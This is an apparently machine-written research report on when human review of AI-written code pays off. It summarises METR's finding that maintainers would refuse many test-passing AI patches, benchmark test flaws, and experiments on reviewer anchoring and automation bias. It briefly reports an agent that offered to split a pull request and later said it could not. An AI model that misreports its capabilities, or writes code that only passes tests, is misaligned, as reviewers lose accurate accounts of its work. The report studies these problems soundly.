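# When Human Review Adds Value to AI-Generated Code

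## What human review of AI-generated code is for and how its value is measured

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Michael Fagan formalized the practice at IBM in 1976 as a line-by-line inspection by a group in long meetings. Most teams today use a lighter version. The author posts the change in a shared tool, and colleagues read it on their own, leave comments, and approve it or ask for more work.

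More and more code comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and revise their own code with little step-by-step direction. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so teams have to decide which changes a person should review. One popular view is that human review is useful for tasks that need complex judgement and adds little for routine code. Testing this view requires being clear about what "value" means, because researchers have measured the value of having a human in the process in inconsistent ways.

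Human review here means a person reads a finished change and approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions. Steering the agent while it is still working is intervention, a different activity that takes different amounts of time and effort.

### One pull request from draft to merge

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company charges a late fee on overdue invoices, and its finance department wants to drop the fee for small amounts. A developer tells an AI agent, "No late fee below 20 euros." The agent finds the function that computes the fee, changes one line, writes a test with a 15-euro invoice, runs all the tests and fixes whatever fails. It then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect before they are merged into the main codebase.

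Automated checks run next. A compiler or type checker looks for incompatible parts of the code, the project's tests run again, and static analysis scans the code for known bad patterns. Many teams add an AI reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one OpenAI built for its Codex agent. This reviewer can read the change, open the rest of the codebase and execute code. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On the late-fee change, such a reviewer might point out that no test covers an invoice of exactly 20 euros, and the agent would add one.

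A person then reviews the change. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, divide this stage into steps: the team decides which changes to review first, and the reviewer learns why the change was made, reads and comments on it, and either accepts it or returns it for revision. The reviewer of the late-fee change notices an ambiguity that the checks did not catch: "below 20 euros" could refer to the original invoice or to what the customer still owes. A customer who has paid 985 euros of a 1,000-euro invoice owes 15, and so avoids the fee only under the second reading. The agent used that reading in both the code and the test, so the test passes. The reviewer asks the finance department, learns that it meant the original invoice, and requests a correction. The agent revises the line and the test, the checks run again, and the reviewer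 approves the merge, which puts the change into the main codebase. If the reviewer had missed the mistake, the team could still have reverted the change later, but some customers would already have escaped a fee they owed.

In practice, exchanges between reviewers and agents can be clumsier. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so but later replied that it could not create one. The conversation took 16 turns. Across the 300 open-source projects studied, conversations in which a person reviewed agent-written code were on average 11.8% longer than those about human-written code.

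The developer who wrote the instruction may also be the person who approves the resulting code. A developer who misunderstood the finance department when writing the instruction is poorly placed to notice the misunderstanding in the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the rate of independent review for agents' pull requests is above or below the rate for human ones depending on whether the analyst counts the developer who wrote the instruction as a reviewer or as the author.

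### The purposes of review

In the late-fee case, the reviewer checked that the agent had built the right thing. People also review code for other reasons. The older literature describes these well, though all of it is about code written by humans.

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 Microsoft employees at work in 2012 and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Finding defects was the top motive for code review for 44% of the programmers. What they call code improvement, which covers readability, consistency and the removal of dead code, was a close second. For fewer programmers, the main motive was to spread knowledge, keep the team aware of changes, or make sure that more than one person knew each part of the system.

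Reviewers' comments did not match their stated goals. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments, 29% concerned code improvement and only 14% concerned defects. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 dealt with logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and 5 dealt with security. Bacchelli and Bird attributed the mismatch to the difficulty of understanding the code under review. Reviewers told them that the hardest part of the job was working out the reason for a change, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding of the code.

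An earlier study, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), reached a similar result by a different method. It classified the defects found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews, after the programmers had already run quick or automated tests. About 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or modify. This is partly because testing had already removed many of the faults that appear when a program runs. Testing also comes before review when an agent repairs its code until the tests pass.

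Poor maintainability still costs money. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two versions of a system with the same functionality. Adding features to the badly structured version took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. It is an open question how far these penalties apply when an agent also does the later work.

Some of this work could always be automated. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which researchers judged that software could accurately detect 38% of the defects they had catalogued from reviews. At the time, teams needed a human reader to find the other 62%.

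Automation affects responsibility least among the purposes of review. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, asked 100 developers at five companies how they expected review to change over five years. Several respondents wanted a human reviewer for AI-generated code on legal and organisational grounds, because a tool cannot be held responsible for a failure. The survey recorded expectations and did not test whether human sign-off makes software safer. If reviewers approve a change they have not understood, they can be blamed for a failure, but their approval does not make one less likely.

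The most direct challenge to all these purposes comes from Monperrus (2026), who argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now find defects, enforce style, explain changes and keep a team informed more cheaply than people can. He adds that people who must approve large volumes of agent-written code end up approving it because it looks right and the tests pass. He bases his argument on earlier studies and reports no new measurements. He would still reserve human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal accountability. His disagreement with defenders of review is therefore largely about which changes need a human reviewer. He expects agents to be sufficient for most bug fixes and incremental features, and the late-fee change would probably be labelled as one of those.

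### Three comparisons

A report that "humans and AI together do better" can rest on any of three comparisons.

- **A person with AI against a person without it.** This measures what the AI contributes. It is the natural comparison for a company deciding whether to buy a coding tool.
- **A person with AI against the AI alone.** For code, the baseline is the agent's change as it stood after the automated checks, merged with no human reading. The difference is what the reviewer contributed.
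- **Human review against automated review.** Here two kinds of reader examine the same changes, and the interesting quantity is what the person finds that the machine misses.

Only comparisons with the AI alone or with automated review measure what the human adds. Studies that compare people with and without AI are far more common, and readers easily mistake them for evidence in favor of human oversight.

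Whether combining people with AI counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The combination was therefore 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. When people classified pictures of birds instead, with the same study design and an equally accurate AI, they reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it.

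Vaccaro and colleagues call it human augmentation when a human and an AI together beat the human alone, and human-AI synergy when they beat both the human alone and the AI alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, they found that the combination beat humans alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. Their follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a gain of 0.53 over humans alone across 1,955 results and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better performer. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so more than nine in ten cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI alone.

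The experiments behind these averages span many tasks and their results vary enormously, so the averages should not be used as an estimate for code review. Synergy is also a stricter standard than a team needs when deciding about review. If an expert working alone would write better code than the agent, the expert's review can improve the agent's code a good deal without producing synergy. The team may be happy with that because the agent is so much faster than the expert.

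Comparisons of human and automated reviewers can also mislead. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by human reviewers and 16.6% of those made by AI reviewers. This gap may overstate the human advantage, because developers may accept a colleague's suggestion out of deference and ignore a sound one from a bot. The AI reviewers also made more than three times as many suggestions, and nearly all their reviews in the sample concerned human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed the code after 52.7% of the comments from an automated reviewer that OpenAI had tuned to raise fewer false alarms. The two studies count different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that uptake depends heavily on how selective a reviewer is. Neither study counts the defects that every reader missed.

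Differences in what reviewers comment on are more informative. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments in Zhong and colleagues' sample were about code improvement or defects. Human reviewers also wrote about those, but they asked what a change was for, discussed testing, and pointed authors to conventions elsewhere in the project as well. When people reviewed agent-written code, 17% of their comments were questions asked to understand the code, like the one that exposed the late-fee mistake.

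### Routine generation and complex judgement

The claim that review matters mostly for complex work is circular unless complexity is defined independently of whether review turned out to matter. Complexity can be defined by how completely the requirements specify what the code must do and how much of the code's correctness a machine can check.

Routine generation is work in which the requirements are fully stated and automated checks can largely settle whether the code meets them. In a complex judgement task, the requirements leave something open, or success depends on context, design or priorities that the checks do not capture, or both. How fully the requirements are stated and how much the checks can settle are both matters of degree.

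A team needs a program that converts files from one published format to another. The two specifications define what counts as valid, and a machine can convert thousands of sample files, convert them back and compare the results. This is routine generation even if the program runs to 2,000 lines. It is no longer routine when the program must handle cases the specifications don't cover. If half of the customer's old files break the format in undocumented ways, someone has to decide what the converter should do with them, because round-trip tests can't determine that.

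**A one-line change to a payment rule.** The late-fee change fails both tests. The instruction had two readings, and the automated check could not show which was intended because the agent had derived the check from one of them. If the finance department had supplied a written rule with worked examples, including the customer who still owes 15 euros on a large invoice, the same line of code would have been routine, though its stakes would have been just as high. Complexity in this sense is separate from size and stakes, although people often confuse the three.

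A company choosing a system architecture must decide whether to build its product as one program or as a dozen services that communicate over a network. The right choice depends on how fast the company will grow, what its engineers know and which failures it can tolerate. An agent can produce a working version of either design, and both can pass every test on the day of the merge, but the consequences of the choice appear a year or two later.

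Most pull requests mix the two kinds of work, so the labels fit parts of a change better than whole projects. An agent's work on the architecture will include thousands of routine lines, and the converter may contain one real decision about how to handle malformed dates. A study that sorts tasks by length or programming language does not test the claim at issue.

### The net value of a review

Suppose a change has passed the automated checks, and a team wonders whether a person should read it. The expected net value of the review is

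p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·r·K

where

- **p** is the chance that the change still contains a serious defect
- **d** is the chance that the reviewer finds the defect and gets it fixed
- **L** is the loss the team avoids by fixing it before the merge
- **c** is the cost of reviewing, in the reviewer's time and in delay
- **r** is the chance that the reviewer blocks or spoils a change that was sound
- **K** is the cost of doing so.

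The expression follows from two cases. With probability p the change is defective, and the review saves L if the reviewer catches the defect, which happens with probability d. With probability 1 − p the change is sound, and the review can only do harm, which it does with probability r at a cost of K. The review itself costs c in both cases. Trębacz and colleagues use almost the same expression to decide whether a single finding by the AI reviewer is worth showing to a person: the chance that the finding is correct times the saving, minus the cost of verifying it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm.

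Rearranging the terms shows how likely a defect must be before review pays:

p > (c + r·K) / (d·L + r·K)

If c is larger than d·L, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and no defect rate can justify the review. This happens when the possible loss is small, or when the loss is large but the reviewer is very unlikely to spot the problem.

The formula keeps the claim under test from being true by definition. Complexity tends to raise p, since an agent working from incomplete requirements has more ways to go wrong, and it often raises L, so review becomes more valuable. But complexity also tends to lower d and raise c, which makes review less valuable. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. A reviewer who sees a few hundred changed lines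 of a new architecture may read them long and carefully and still approve a fatal design. For the converter, p may be low, but a short review could still be worth doing if a reviewer can spot the remaining faults quickly. Whether complexity raises or lowers the value of review overall has to be measured.

Stronger automated checks lower p, which weakens the case for a human reader. They may also lower d, because the defects that survive them are likely to be the ones that look right. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives a reason to expect this with language models. A programmer who does not understand a system usually cannot change it successfully, so the attempt exposes their ignorance, but a reviewer can approve a change in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Language models also produce code that looks plausible whether or not it is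 correct, and automation bias, the tendency to check an automated system's output less than it needs, makes the problem worse. Spinellis reasons from general psychology and did not measure reviewers' performance on code.

Evidence on the remaining terms is patchy. For c, developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues reported a median of about three hours of review a week, but this gives little indication of the time spent on any one change. For r, Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an older study of inspections in which 22% of the issues raised were false positives. r should be well below 22%, because that figure is a share of issues rather than of sound changes, and most false positives are presumably dismissed in discussion before they do damage. Researchers seldom report K.

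If "serious defect" means only a fault that users would notice, the formula leaves out most of what reviewers of human-written code used to find. A team that expects to maintain its software for ten years should count bad structure as a defect and include its future cost in L. The formula also accounts for responsibility only to the extent that someone can give it a monetary value.

The formula leaves out knowledge sharing. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may still learn how the late fee works, which is useful the next time it breaks. Monperrus expects explanations written by agents to fill this role, though he concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people learn what nobody has written down. Agarwal and colleagues analysed blog posts and forum threads by practitioners, many of whom worry about a "comprehension debt" that grows as developers stop reading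 their own systems. These are opinions, not measurements, but they point to a weakness in any calculation that treats each change separately. If people learn a system partly by reviewing changes to it, a review that was not worth doing for today's change alone may still have raised d and lowered c for later reviews.

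## Maintainers' verdicts on AI patches that pass the tests

How much a reviewer can add depends on how often code passes its tests but is still unfit to merge. The most direct estimate comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had maintainers of three open-source projects, who have the authority to accept or refuse changes, judge 296 AI-written patches (sets of code edits). Most of the patches had passed the tests of a popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of those that passed.

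### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses issues (bug reports and feature requests) that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that will decide its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which guards against damage to unrelated functions. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both sets.

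Some of the original problems were unfair because the description was vague or the tests required something that wasn't in the description. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one. The 500 that passed make up SWE-bench Verified.

The tasks in METR's sample are small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. Experts found the task descriptions clear and the tests fair, so the work looks like routine code generation. If review adds little to routine code, maintainers should have had few objections to the patches that passed.

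### What METR asked the maintainers to do

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The models' test scores on the 95 problems were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample was not unusually hard.

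The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would in ordinary review, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, so a "rejection" in this study means that the patch was not ready as submitted. A maintainer who requested changes also chose a main reason:

- The patch did not correctly resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
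- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The benchmark's tests cover part of the first two and none of the third.

METR could not run the projects' usual automated checks on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

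METR's counts for the five models total 265 patches that passed the tests. The other 31 seem to come from a side check in which maintainers reviewed patches that had failed. That check covered 27 issues, and the tests had failed a valid patch in only one of them. METR therefore counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

### A gap of 24 points after adjustment

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which METR calls golden patches. The projects had merged all of these at the time, and all of them pass the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers approved only 68%. They presumably turn down some good AI patches too, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches maintainers merged on 34% of problems gets an adjusted score of 50%.

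METR reports that merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below test scores before the correction and 24.2 points below after it. These figures imply that, per 100 problems, a model passed the tests on an average of about 57.6 and won a maintainer's approval on about 22.7, or 33.4 after the correction, which divides by 0.68. Maintainers therefore refused about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after the correction. METR describes the adjusted result as "roughly half". LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), a press account, presents 24.2 points as the uncorrected difference between merge rates and benchmark scores, which understates how often the maintainers objected.

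The correction assumes that maintainers reject 32% of sound changes and never approve a bad one, but neither assumption is certain. Maintainers may have recognised some golden patches and approved them more readily, in which case the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted gap is too large. The baseline also rests on only 47 patches. Because of sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

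Many of the refused patches were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated each patch's progress towards being ready to merge, and golden patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted an AI patch as a success if it was rated at least 80%, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. If every merged patch also met that threshold, about 11 of the 35 refused patches per 100 problems needed only minor work, and the other 24 needed more.

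The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest patches, so it is unclear from these figures whether pytest's larger gap reflects a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

### Why maintainers refused patches

METR also expressed each model's results as the time a person would need to complete a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

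| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length at 50% success, judged by tests | Task length at 50% success, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

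METR warns that these lengths are unstable because the benchmark's tasks span a narrow range and the estimates extrapolate beyond it. Still, the length is much shorter for every model under the maintainers' standard.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more mergeable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and still did not work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, more patches passed the tests, and a good number of failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

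**Defects the tests missed.** When a maintainer says that a patch does not fix the issue or breaks other code, the tests have missed a fault. Other researchers have found such faults without asking maintainers. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared agents' patches with the official fixes using automatically generated tests. On average, 29.6% of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the official fix on at least one generated test. This is not a defect rate, because a difference in behaviour can be harmless.

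*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) shows how hard it is to decide which differences matter. It examines 60 patches for Django, a web framework, that passed the Verified tests but failed a stricter set, and reclassifies eight of them as correct. In seven cases the stricter test checked a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test itself was broken. The paper also examines 30 patches that passed both sets and finds that three were wrong, because the official fix handled some input that the patch did not and no test covered that input.

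The stricter tests therefore gave the correct result for 52 of the 60 patches. Better tests could catch much of what maintainers reject as "wrong behaviour", so the rejections of this kind in METR's study overstate how much a human reviewer would add in a project with stronger checks.

**Standards that a tool could enforce.** The maintainers in METR's study had no linter, a program that flags formatting errors and breaches of coding rules. In an ordinary project, a linter would often have flagged such problems before a person reviewed the patch, and the agent could have fixed them. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites earlier work in which many patches passed the unit tests but failed a project's wider automated checks because of style or hidden damage to other functions. In an earlier, smaller METR study of 18 tasks from two large repositories, agents often wrote working code that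 was unusable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

METR's "code quality" category combines violations that a linter would flag with objections that only an experienced reader would raise, so the share that tools could remove is unknown. This matters a good deal for the value of review because the newer Claude models' failures had shifted most toward code quality.

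**Objections that need judgement.** Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark in which maintainers write down what a patch must do to be mergeable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) gives an example of an objection that is hard to automate. One task asks for a new function through which a program should print all its warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line will go there and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer made this a reason to refuse the patch.

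Once someone has written that rule down, a machine can apply it. FrontierCode uses tests and shell commands where it can, automatic limits on which files a patch may touch, and a language model that compares the code with written criteria. Recognizing that the rule matters takes judgement. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which makes sense for a benchmark that many models will take but not for a single 17-line fix. Rules that apply across a project are more worth the effort, because every later patch can be checked against them.

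Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. Some refusals probably are a matter of opinion, but the warning function shows that maintainers can also object to working code because of a foreseeable fault.

The benchmark's task descriptions cover what the program should do but omit most of what maintainers expect of its code. An agent can meet every stated requirement and still break an unstated one, so a short task with good tests may be less routine than it looks.

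### What the verdicts leave open

The agents had one attempt, whereas the golden patches were final versions, which human contributors had usually revised after comments. METR says that it did not compare humans and AI on equal terms, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The study also does not show whether an agent that received the maintainer's comments would have produced a good patch on the second try, and much of a review's value comes from that kind of improvement.

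A maintainer's refusal does not prove that a patch would have caused harm. Nobody merged these patches to see which caused trouble, so how much harm their faults would have done is unknown. Approval is also weak evidence that a patch is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine of them brought no significant gain or slowed the main workload.

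The 68% baseline shows that maintainers differ, or that standards change from year to year. METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, so the study does not directly measure how often two people would agree about the same patch. METR also paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. A volunteer with a long queue of pull requests may read less closely and object less often.

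### The benchmark's decline and the missing repetition

Two weeks before METR published, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered features that the description did not ask for.

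OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce official fixes or details of the problem statements from memory, which is evidence that the problems were in their training data. It recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, explains that such flaws keep appearing because programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, and those tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. Epoch AI, the research group whose test runs METR used, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

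These flaws damage the benchmark as a measure of ability more than METR's comparison, in which the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches. However, if the narrow tests rejected many good patches, METR was wrong to assume that maintainers would have rejected them too, and the true gap is smaller. METR's side check found little sign of this, though it covered only 27 issues, which METR had not picked at random.

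All five models are now old. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, noted that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even large gaps close fast. The study's own trend is too weak to confirm or refute him. METR estimated that adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely vanished when it counted only models that were the best of their time. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* found that a flat line predicted the merge rates better than a rising one. It concluded that models had not become better programmers for over a year, but five data points are too few to support that.

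METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, lists no repeat of the study with later models as of mid-November 2026. The nearest substitute is Cognition's FrontierCode. On *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter standards than the previous version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3%. By this measure, which comes from a company that sells a coding agent, current models still miss many of the requirements that maintainers set.

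A patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, but the score drops to zero if the patch fails any criterion that would block a merge. Those blocking criteria include ordinary tests of behaviour, so low scores may come from patches that automated tests would have stopped anyway. The scores are therefore not merge rates, and they don't show how often a maintainer today would refuse a patch that had passed those tests.

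## Experiments on finding errors in code with AI help

METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests, but nobody knew beforehand what was wrong with each patch, so the study can't show how many faults the maintainers missed. Measuring that requires code with known errors, which two controlled experiments run in or before 2024 used. In one, teams of researchers checked code that social scientists had written for their own published papers. In the other, professional developers reviewed small programs, mostly from public code collections, to which the experimenters had added defects. Neither experiment had people review AI-written code.

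### Checking published research with ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of about three people across seven one-day events in 2024. 33 teams worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves. They uploaded the files, asked ChatGPT what to do, and ran its code on their own computers if ChatGPT could not run it. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

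Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the paper's results by running the original code, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The organisers had chosen papers with coding errors that they knew about but had not made public. They classed an error as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example by corrupting one of the main variables.

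| Outcome | No AI | ChatGPT assisting | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

**Reproduction.** This was the most routine of the three tasks. The organisers had already reproduced the results by changing little more than file paths. ChatGPT made no measurable difference for people who could run the code themselves. The AI-led teams did far worse, but they were at a disadvantage because ChatGPT could run only Python and the original code was in Stata or R. Current coding agents can run commands on a user's machine, so this gap is probably much smaller today.

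The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of minor errors they found. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences between events and teams, the gap was about one major error per team, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of that gap depends on the measure. The number of major errors varied widely between teams, and much of the unaided teams' advantage came from those working in Stata. AI-assisted teams missed a share of known errors only 4 percentage points higher than unaided teams did, a difference that could easily be chance. The two measures can differ if some papers contain many errors, or if teams found errors that were not on the organisers' list.

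All three groups missed most of the known errors, with the average team overlooking 85%. Combined with the adjusted differences between groups, this implies that unaided teams found roughly 22% of the errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. Teams also reported an average of 0.68 false errors, compared with about 1.9 real ones, and the number of false errors did not differ significantly between groups.

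A robustness check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to the paper's method to count as good. Every unaided and AI-assisted team proposed at least one good check, as did 83% of the AI-led teams. The AI-led teams came closer to the others here than on reproduction, even though choosing a good check takes more judgement than running someone else's code.

The data do not clearly show that people contributed more to finding errors than to reproducing results. Unaided teams found seven times as many major errors as AI-led teams and were only two and a half times as likely to reproduce the results. But in standard deviations, the gap was larger for reproduction (about 1.5) than for major errors (0.8). Comparing AI-assisted with AI-led teams best approximates what a person adds to an AI. The difference between them is large and clear for reproduction. For major errors, the raw averages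 differ threefold, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

Error detection was the only task on which people did significantly better without ChatGPT than with it. The experiment does not show why, but Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the AI or put in less effort once they could share responsibility with it. Participants became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well their team did, so they had little external reason to persist. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although their teams had been no faster at reproducing results or finding errors.

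### Three kinds of code review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to everyday code review. They took six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, each with a Java and a Python version. The versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. They planted 48 defects across the 12 versions. About seven in ten concerned structure or documentation, and the rest made the program behave wrongly. For example, one of the latter made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

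The 29 professional developers produced 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

- The developer reviewed the program unaided.
- The developer started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4.
- The developer started from a review that listed every planted defect. The experimenters had written it, but they told the developer that an AI had.

Developers who started from a supplied review could delete its comments, edit them or add their own.

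Developers identified a median of 50% of the planted defects per review, both when they worked unaided and when they started from ChatGPT's comments. With the complete list, the median was 100%, because they kept nearly everything on it.

ChatGPT's help increased the average number of issues that developers reported from 7.7 to 11.8. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT suggested averaged 1.6. The researchers concluded that an automated first review led people to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

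"High severity" is a loose term here. It refers to the planted defects as a group, many of which were untidy code, and the two raters agreed only moderately. The experiment is also small. Its best estimate is that ChatGPT's review did not change the odds of finding a planted defect, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. A reviewer who would find half the defects unaided could find anywhere from a third to two-thirds with ChatGPT's review.

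The supplied reviews did not save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 with ChatGPT's review, and 57 with the complete list, though these differences were not statistically significant. A developer who receives a correct comment still has to understand it and check it against the code.

Developers rated their confidence in their own reviews at 3.5 out of 5 when unaided, 3.7 with ChatGPT's review and 3.8 with the complete list. These differences were not significant either, even though reviews based on the complete list contained about twice as many of the planted defects as unaided ones. A reviewer's confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to how many defects are left.

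### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, can lead a reviewer to overlook a defect because the system did not report it (an error of omission) or to accept a false report (an error of commission). Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to a given starting point. If a reviewer starts with a list of problems, the list draws attention to the lines it mentions and away from the rest.

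Tufano and colleagues found signs of anchoring. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines of code, compared with 407 for those given the complete list and 371 for those given ChatGPT's review. Reviewers given a list mostly stayed with the places it mentioned, whereas unaided reviewers of the same program often looked in different places from one another.

The detection rates also suggest anchoring. ChatGPT's own reviews identified 42% of the planted defects on average. If unaided people find half of the defects and ChatGPT's detections are independent of theirs, the two together should find about 71%. The actual figure was 50%. Anchoring would explain the shortfall, but so would overlap, since defects that are easy for ChatGPT to spot may also be easy for people. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, although the narrower spread of comments suggests that anchoring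 played some part.

The evidence on errors of commission, where developers accept false reports, is weaker. Developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews, but the researchers did not establish how many of those were wrong, so the high rate could reflect either misplaced trust or sound judgement. Researchers could test this directly by adding false issues to the reviews and counting how many of them developers keep.

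Reviewers' attention is easy to influence even without AI. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment with 106 participants in which people were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the review. In another, with 85 participants, existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. A list of possible problems can therefore help by alerting reviewers to a kind of problem, but it can hurt if they assume the list is complete.

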